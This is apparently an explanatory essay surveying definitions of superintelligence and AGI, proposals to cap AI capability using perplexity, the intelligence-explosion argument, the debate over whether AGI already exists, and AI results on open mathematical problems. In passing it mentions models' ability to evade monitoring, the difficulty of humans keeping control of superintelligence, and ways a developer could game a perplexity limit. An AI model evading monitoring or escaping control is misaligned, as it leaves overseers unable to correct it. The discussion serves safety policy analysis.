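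The word "personal" describes who gets the system and who chooses its goals, not how capable it is. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned, in remarks quoted by Giella, that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If he is right, Meta would have to explain how individual users could keep control of such a system.

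Microsoft's term, "humanist superintelligence", restricts the system's scope and autonomy. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a superintelligence team to pursue it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes him as saying this advanced AI would "work for, in service of, people and humanity." In an essay, Suleyman wrote that such systems would tend to be specific to one domain, and he ruled out an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. His leading example was "medical superintelligence", with expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis.

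Under Bostrom's definition, a system that is excellent at diagnosis and little else is not a superintelligence, and neither is the chess program. "Expert-level" performance isn't even superhuman. Suleyman's goal is perhaps the most reassuring of these, but partly because he uses the word "superintelligence" for something much less powerful. If Microsoft announced that it had built a medical superintelligence, we would learn almost nothing about how close anyone was to Good's machine.

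Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founding announcement doesn't define the product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever compared it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet but could learn to do any job. This is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than to Good's machine, which surpasses everyone as soon as it is built. A system might fit Sutskever's description and still be worse than an average accountant when it first starts the job.

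### Definitions for prohibition and for government

People who want to stop superintelligence also have to define it. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable.

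"All humans" could mean every individual or everyone working together. A system might design a better aeroplane than any single engineer could, but a worse one than Boeing. For a ban, the first reading would be safer because it would apply earlier. But under either reading the definition describes a finished system, and a regulator would need to know before training whether a model would meet it.

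The official American definition is much broader. President Trump's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), borrows an existing legal definition of AI, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for models that had reached superintelligence or were close to it.

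| Usage | Compared with | What counts | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest people | All intellectual activities | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, presumably the best | Virtually all domains of interest | Not specified |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Experts and AGI | Most domains | Not specified |
| Amodei's "powerful AI", 2024 | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, and remote work | Required |
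| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not specified | Not specified; for Sutskever, learning any job | Not specified |
| Meta, 2025 | Humans | Everything | Not specified, but users choose the goals |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Experts | Particular fields, such as medicine | High autonomy excluded |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified |
| US government, 2026 | Nobody | Predictions, recommendations and decisions | Not required |

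### Perplexity as a measure of superintelligence

Wang's "1000x smarter" has no unit. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI tried to supply one in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and Greg Brockman that argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

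For a yardstick, they recommended perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that really come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

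perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

*Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the example of a model that assigns the three words in "the dog barks" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their product is 0.03, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.03, or about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely words. A better model might assign the same words probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, for a perplexity of about 2.0, while a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

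Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is 1.17 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text.

Guessing the next word can be a measure of intelligence because good guesses can require a lot of understanding. Sutskever's example is a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. A model that has worked out who did it will predict the name better than one that hasn't. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI just make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Older evidence links prediction to ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted how models did on 12 sets of tasks regardless of model size, and that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below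 a threshold.

OpenAI's figures also fit the idea fairly well. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

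OpenAI measured all this on a small private dataset taken from its own code, so a model could get better at predicting what OpenAI's programmers write without getting better at predicting what anyone else writes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this.

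A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't measure how AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at next-token prediction than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI was already superhuman when it could barely do arithmetic. Perplexity can show that one model is further along than another, which may be enough for setting limits, but the threshold for "smarter than people" has to come from some other test.

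### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for things like solving a problem or writing code that works. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples, with scores on a general capability index called AECI:

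| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost identical on OpenAI's measure, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

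Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the figure by altering the training data or the test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test that included one. The company could claim that the model was extremely weak. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

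The third is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That slowdown might still be worthwhile, and Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal despite its gaps.

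Pachocki had conceded in his post that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". His disagreement with Kaplan is mostly about emphasis. Kaplan prefers to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right for safety, since any of these could become dangerous even if perplexity didn't change. But none of them is a single measure of how far AI exceeds people, and there may not be one, since a system can be a thousand times faster than a person at arithmetic and no better at telling a joke.

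### The step from AGI to superintelligence

Kaplan's third measure matters because of an argument Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

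Many people now apply the argument to AGI, which only has to match people, but AGI by some definitions would be no use for AI research. A system at the median of a sample of ordinary adults couldn't do the work, since most adults can't. A system that did most paid work but was poor at research could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The argument therefore has to start from AI that can do what the best AI researchers do. That AI wouldn't need to be smarter than they are at first, because a company could run a great many copies at high speed.

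The argument also needs a premise that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is roughly that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. A toy model shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research faster but uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling is harder.

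| Effect of each doubling on the next | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| Takes half as long | 23 months |
| Takes the same time | 60 months |
| Takes 20% longer | 89 months |

In the first case the doublings get closer together so quickly that the model predicts infinitely many of them within two years. That can't happen, but a few doublings would be enough to matter. In the last case AI improves itself indefinitely without an explosion. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if research speeds up by more than the problems get harder.

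The record of other technologies gives some reason to doubt that it would. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad relies partly on such evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). AI research also needs experiments, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for training runs to finish and for someone to build the chips. Amodei argues more generally that the speed of the physical world and the need for data would limit what powerful AI could achieve with its extra intelligence.

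There is also some direct evidence that AI isn't yet good enough to begin the process. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. This counts against the claim that AI can already replace its developers, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2027, given how quickly models have been improving at other things.

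People who expect a rapid step can respond to the point about chips that some progress comes from using the same chips more efficiently. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that he expects AI to contribute to it. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and that these would most likely build smarter systems even under a perplexity cap. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures is consistent with this view, but it could also come from larger training runs or a few good human ideas, and one bend in a graph isn't enough to establish how the returns will change over several more doublings.

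If the premise about returns is false, superintelligence could still arrive through ordinary progress, but it would take longer. AGI would probably exist for years before superintelligence did.

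## Whether behaviour alone shows that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and their article appeared seven months before OpenAI released Astra.

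### The argument

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their argument then has roughly five steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We can tell that other people have it from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
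4. Current language models behave at least as impressively as the people we credit with general intelligence.
5. We should therefore conclude that these models have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues mostly assume the first step. They mention the view that nobody, not even people, has general intelligence, but set it aside. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

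For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes the lowest as basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They think models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is irrelevant because hardly any people reach it. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind.

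### The Turing test

Their evidence for the lowest tier includes a Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article.) The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives the full design. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. In each round, the interrogator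 chatted with a human and an AI at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human.

Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

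| System | Persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The result doesn't depend on the five-minute limit. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators still chose GPT-5 59% of the time and ELIZA only 17%.

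Passing the Turing test is poor evidence of intelligence, though. GPT-4.5 passed about twice as often when it was told to use slang, which did not make it more intelligent. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write working computer programs and ELIZA can do almost nothing. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

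Chen and colleagues' case would not be much weaker without this result, because it relies more on the expert tier. Most of their critics object to the second and third steps anyway.

### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It passes a typed test by looking up the conversation so far and printing the stored reply. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised the same objection in the Daily Nous discussion. He wrote that nobody would call such a machine intelligent, though they would say that of the people who programmed it.

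Nobody could build a lookup table with a reply to every plausible message. Messages in Jones and Bergen's test could be up to 300 characters long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies roughly 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible messages of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes in a standard format. That is enough space for fewer than three billion such messages, so the model must produce its replies in some way other than looking them up.

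Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good behaviour is possible without intelligence. The example does show this. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can behave well without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

The lookup table is a counterexample to defining intelligence as behaviour. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who can treat behaviour as good evidence of intelligence without claiming that it is a guarantee. Such a table is also the most famous unintelligent explanation for intelligent behaviour, and we already know that language models do not work that way.

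### How the system was built

Maudlin's other, more serious objection is that it would be irrational to judge a language model by its behaviour while ignoring what we know about how that behaviour is produced. We can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant. A glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelves. Similarly, when a person writes a good essay, we know that a human brain produced it, unless the person secretly used a phone. We know that a language model's essay was produced very differently. Maudlin would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which had presumably evolved somewhat as we did.

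The same behaviour can be strong evidence of general intelligence in a person but weak evidence of it in a program. To use invented numbers, suppose that a person or program with general intelligence writes a good essay 90% of the time, and that a person without it does so 1% of the time. A good essay then multiplies the odds that its human author has general intelligence by 90. But if a program that only imitates essays could write a good one 45% of the time, the same essay would only double the odds that a program has general intelligence.

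Language models are trained to imitate human writing, which is a real problem for the third step. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. But he makes an exception for computer code, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Imitation is a good explanation of convincing small talk but a much worse one of a correct solution to a new problem, because looking like other programs isn't enough to make a program run.

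Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that we credit individuals with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than models now provide. This is true, but weak evidence is enough in the case of people only because human abilities tend to be correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. If they are right, a few impressive results are much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

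Maudlin's point therefore justifies asking for more and better behavioural evidence from machines. But when another commenter asked whether a system very unlike a human could ever perform well enough to count as intelligent, he went further and answered that performance alone could never be enough, citing the look-up table. We never have to judge on performance alone, however, because we also know how large a model is and roughly what it was trained on, which can rule out some of the ways it could perform well without intelligence.

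Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that people and language models aren't equally mysterious. Engineers designed models to predict the next token, and he thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour. To establish AGI, in his view, we would need behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

This standard seems too strict, because no machine that we fully understood could meet it, however capable it was. If neuroscientists explained every human thought in terms of brain cells, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also doesn't explain much by itself, since that is equally true of a model that gets a legal question right and one that gets it wrong. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

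In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) compares AI to stage magic. However impressive a trick is, we know it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. Feser thinks computers are equally incapable of real intelligence, by which he means forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning.

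The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a magician only appears to saw someone in half, while a computer that produces a valid proof has really produced one. Feser can reply that the proof means something only to us. But that objection is about understanding, and it doesn't show which tasks a machine can do, which is what most definitions of AGI are about.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they hadn't seen before. This didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the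 models stayed confident while people became more cautious. Agreement on the easy cases had hidden this difference. Researchers can test the objection because such differences eventually show up in behaviour, which is a reason to test models more widely or to run experiments on how they reach their answers.

### Lack of a body

Several critics argue that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They attribute the demand for a body to "anthropocentric bias".

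Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their definition shifts during the argument. They first define general intelligence by the tasks a human can do. When someone points out that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, they call the comparison with humans a bias. Story says the radio alien might well be intelligent, but it wouldn't have general intelligence as they first defined it.

Story is right that they can't use people as the standard and then dismiss a human ability as irrelevant because it is human. They could fix this by defining "cognitive tasks" from the start to exclude movement, as many definitions of AGI do. Their conclusion would then be narrower, covering the mental work that people can do through a computer but hardly applying to nursing or carpentry, which mix thinking with movement.

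Hawking is also a poor example of a mind without a body, because he could move normally until he was about 20. His case shows that an adult can stay intelligent after losing most movement, but not that intelligence can develop without a body. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks the real reason to require embodiment is that an intelligent system must adapt to feedback from its environment. A system could do that in a simulated world, without arms or legs.

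A related worry is that text leaves out much of what people know. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Policy or politics sometimes influences judges, but they leave this out of their written opinions, so it is missing from the opinions used to train a model. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a brilliant foreign lawyer would have the same problem, though she could learn about the unwritten reasons by working in a court.

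Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) go further in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, describing human intelligence as social and collective as well as embodied. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon surpass humanity as a whole. It is less relevant to Chen and colleagues' argument, which compares models with individual people.

### Lack of independent goals

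Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form goals of their own or act without a prompt. They compare the models with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't necessary for intelligence.

Conner found this reply far too quick. He argued that it is at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued in more detail that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a general intelligence has to decide what is worth doing. If a user always makes that decision, the commenter said, the general intelligence belongs to the user. The commenter added that people believed the oracle had purposes of its own and had chosen to wait for questions.

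Another participant replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and try another approach when they get stuck. Companies also have commercial and safety reasons to prevent their products from developing unpredictable goals, so the lack of such goals is partly a design choice.

Both sides are partly right, because "goals" can mean intermediate goals or ultimate ones. AGI clearly needs to be able to set intermediate goals, since a system that couldn't would fail at most long tasks. It is much less clear that AGI needs ultimate goals of its own. An accountant who works only on what her clients request is no less intelligent for it. Choosing what to work on is also a mental task, and managers and scientists are paid to do it well, but a model can attempt it when asked, and we can test whether its answers are good. Whether the model would have raised the question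 unprompted matters more for safety than for a definition based on tasks.

### No lasting learning after training

A model's inability to keep learning after release is harder to dismiss. Even a forum post titled *AGI is Here*, which based its case on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, admitted that these models weren't the AGI people had expected, since many had assumed AGI would learn continuously.

According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand things such as "instant learning" that we don't require of individual people. But critics usually complain that language models lack much more ordinary abilities, such as remembering a correction the next morning. David Duffy offered a better defence on Daily Nous. He compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and said that such deficits don't mean someone lacks general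 intelligence.

Duffy's comparison shows that a being can be intelligent despite very poor memory, but not that it can do almost all the mental tasks that people can. Someone with severe amnesia can't learn a new profession in the ordinary way or take over a colleague's project for six months. Chen and colleagues use a task-based definition, so they have to count these as failures. Whether a model still does "almost all" of the tasks depends on how many of them need lasting memory and how well saved notes can replace it.

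### Heavy use of data

Children learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good at chess as one who took a year.

This argument works if intelligence means what a system can do, but not if it means, as Chollet thinks, how efficiently the system learns. Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that the disparity is too large for the chess comparison to hold. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model just absorbs an enormous amount of data. A commenter on Leiter Reports compared the models' achievements to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, pointing to a bird's flight path and claiming to have achieved flight.

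A cannonball can travel through the air like a bird, but it can't turn round or land on a branch, so matching a result isn't the same as matching an ability. If it could do those things too, the amount of gunpowder used to launch it would be no reason to deny that it could fly. Similarly, a model's heavy use of data is mainly a warning that it may be weak on tasks unlike those in its training, which can be checked by giving it such tasks.

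### False statements made confidently

Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that language models hallucinate by saying that hallucinations were becoming less common and that people also confidently assert false memories.

Freschi answered that the comparison relies on the word "hallucination", which suggests a human failing. She said that a model has just picked the wrong statistical association, which is why it can make mistakes that no person would. Another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict.

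The professor is the more important example. People make mistakes too, so mistakes alone can't disqualify a machine. But people have the mental ability to tell roughly when they might be wrong, and that ability determines how much others have to check their work. The news study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite suggests that the models it tested had too little of this ability. A model without it could still be generally intelligent, but it would fall short of people in more than accuracy.

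### Whether language models were general from the start

More than two years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had declared that AGI had arrived. Their 2023 essay in Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people remember it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to remember early language models the same way.

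Their main evidence was that models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. Musser points out that people don't work this way. Some people with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated.

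This claim is more modest than Chen and colleagues' and easier to defend, because it is about breadth rather than reaching a human standard. The comparison with ENIAC is a little generous to early language models, which attempted far more tasks than they could do well, whereas ENIAC did the calculations it was programmed for more or less correctly.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, doesn't consider even today's systems general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason much better. No person could meet this standard, because it requires learning much better than people do, so it would suit superintelligence better than AGI.

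Ben Goertzel objects that current AI lacks a creative spark. He had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. But AGI only has to match people, so if Astra could do everything Goertzel can, it would practically be AGI. His point about creativity is stronger because it identifies something he can do and Astra, in his view, can't.

### What has changed since February 2026

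Some objections rested on claims about the models that no longer hold. One commenter on Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect language models would ever produce original proofs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the models' early mathematical results as mostly recombining existing techniques, on problems that were sometimes obscure rather than deep. Since then, GPT-5.6 has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is hard without original proofs. If any of these results counts as revolutionary, models have reached what Chen and colleagues call the superhuman tier in mathematics, which they said AGI didn't need.

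There is also less reason now for Conner's worry about adapting to feedback. By September, Astra had a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, so it is no longer reasonable to say that language models can't learn from an environment while acting in it. However, the games are simple and somebody else designed the goals, so the result doesn't show that a model could cope with a hospital ward.

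Other objections have changed less. Astra's score doesn't settle the question of lasting learning, because keeping its reasoning during a game is different from retaining a skill for years. Leading models still train on vast amounts of data. Rates of false statements and overconfidence vary between models, so a study of older models can't establish them for the newest ones. These are all factual questions that a future model's results could resolve.

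No new model could answer the look-up table argument, Feser's argument about meaning or Story's charge that the definition shifts, because none of these depends on how well AI performs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly objects that higher benchmark scores don't show a system has the structure general intelligence needs, because the benchmarks don't test for all of it. Better tests could cover more of that structure. New models could partly answer Maudlin's point about how a system was built. It will always be rational to take a model's training into account, but the more often models solve problems that their training data couldn't have contained, the less of their success imitation can explain.

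## Mathematics and research as evidence of human-level reasoning

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest examples of problems a model can't solve just by imitating its training data. In 2025 the best evidence of AI's mathematical ability still came from exams, whose writers already knew the answers. By December 2026 it came from open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. AI has done much worse at other kinds of research, so it is harder to say what the proofs show about reasoning in general.

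### Exams

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, within the students' time limit. Both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Olympiad graders marked DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and a few of them solved the problem that both models missed. The models reasoned about as well as a very gifted teenager on problems that need ingenuity but little advanced knowledge.

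FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, requires far more knowledge. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Each problem has one answer, often a very large number, so a short program can check it and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, as short research projects. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of Tier 4, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the scores OpenAI listed are consistent with a set of 41 problems. If the set was that size, Astra missed only one.

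OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of the original problems and solutions, so contamination is a reasonable worry. That access probably explains little of Astra's result, though, because Claude Fable 5, from a rival company that presumably had no such access, scored 90.2%. A more basic limitation is that the program marks only the final answer, so a model can work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and get full marks without proving anything.

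Astra did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 specialist questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, and TechSpot noted that it trailed several Claude models, the best of which scored 65.0%. Astra's score is hard to interpret because the exam depends heavily on obscure knowledge and some of its official answers are probably wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. Still, a model can evidently be nearly perfect at very hard mathematics and rank only third or fourth on specialist questions.

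### Open problems

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was yet a major breakthrough. The first came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only barely faster than the number of points. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to show that it can grow faster than that. People improved substantially on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself" (quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math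 problem* (2026)).

Four more famous problems followed in the next seven months:

| Problem | Origin | AI result in 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | False (OpenAI model, May) | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False in three or more dimensions (Claude Fable, July) | A short calculation |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, 2002 | True (OpenAI model, October) | Proof-checking software |
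| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (Claude and Levent Alpöge, November) | Several independent proof checkers |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Grew out of a question Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 | False (OpenAI model, December) | Proof-checking software |

The four-dimensional result concerns "exotic" spheres, which are shapes that can be matched to an ordinary sphere point for point without tearing, but always with a crease somewhere. The conjecture was that none exist in four dimensions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model constructed them.

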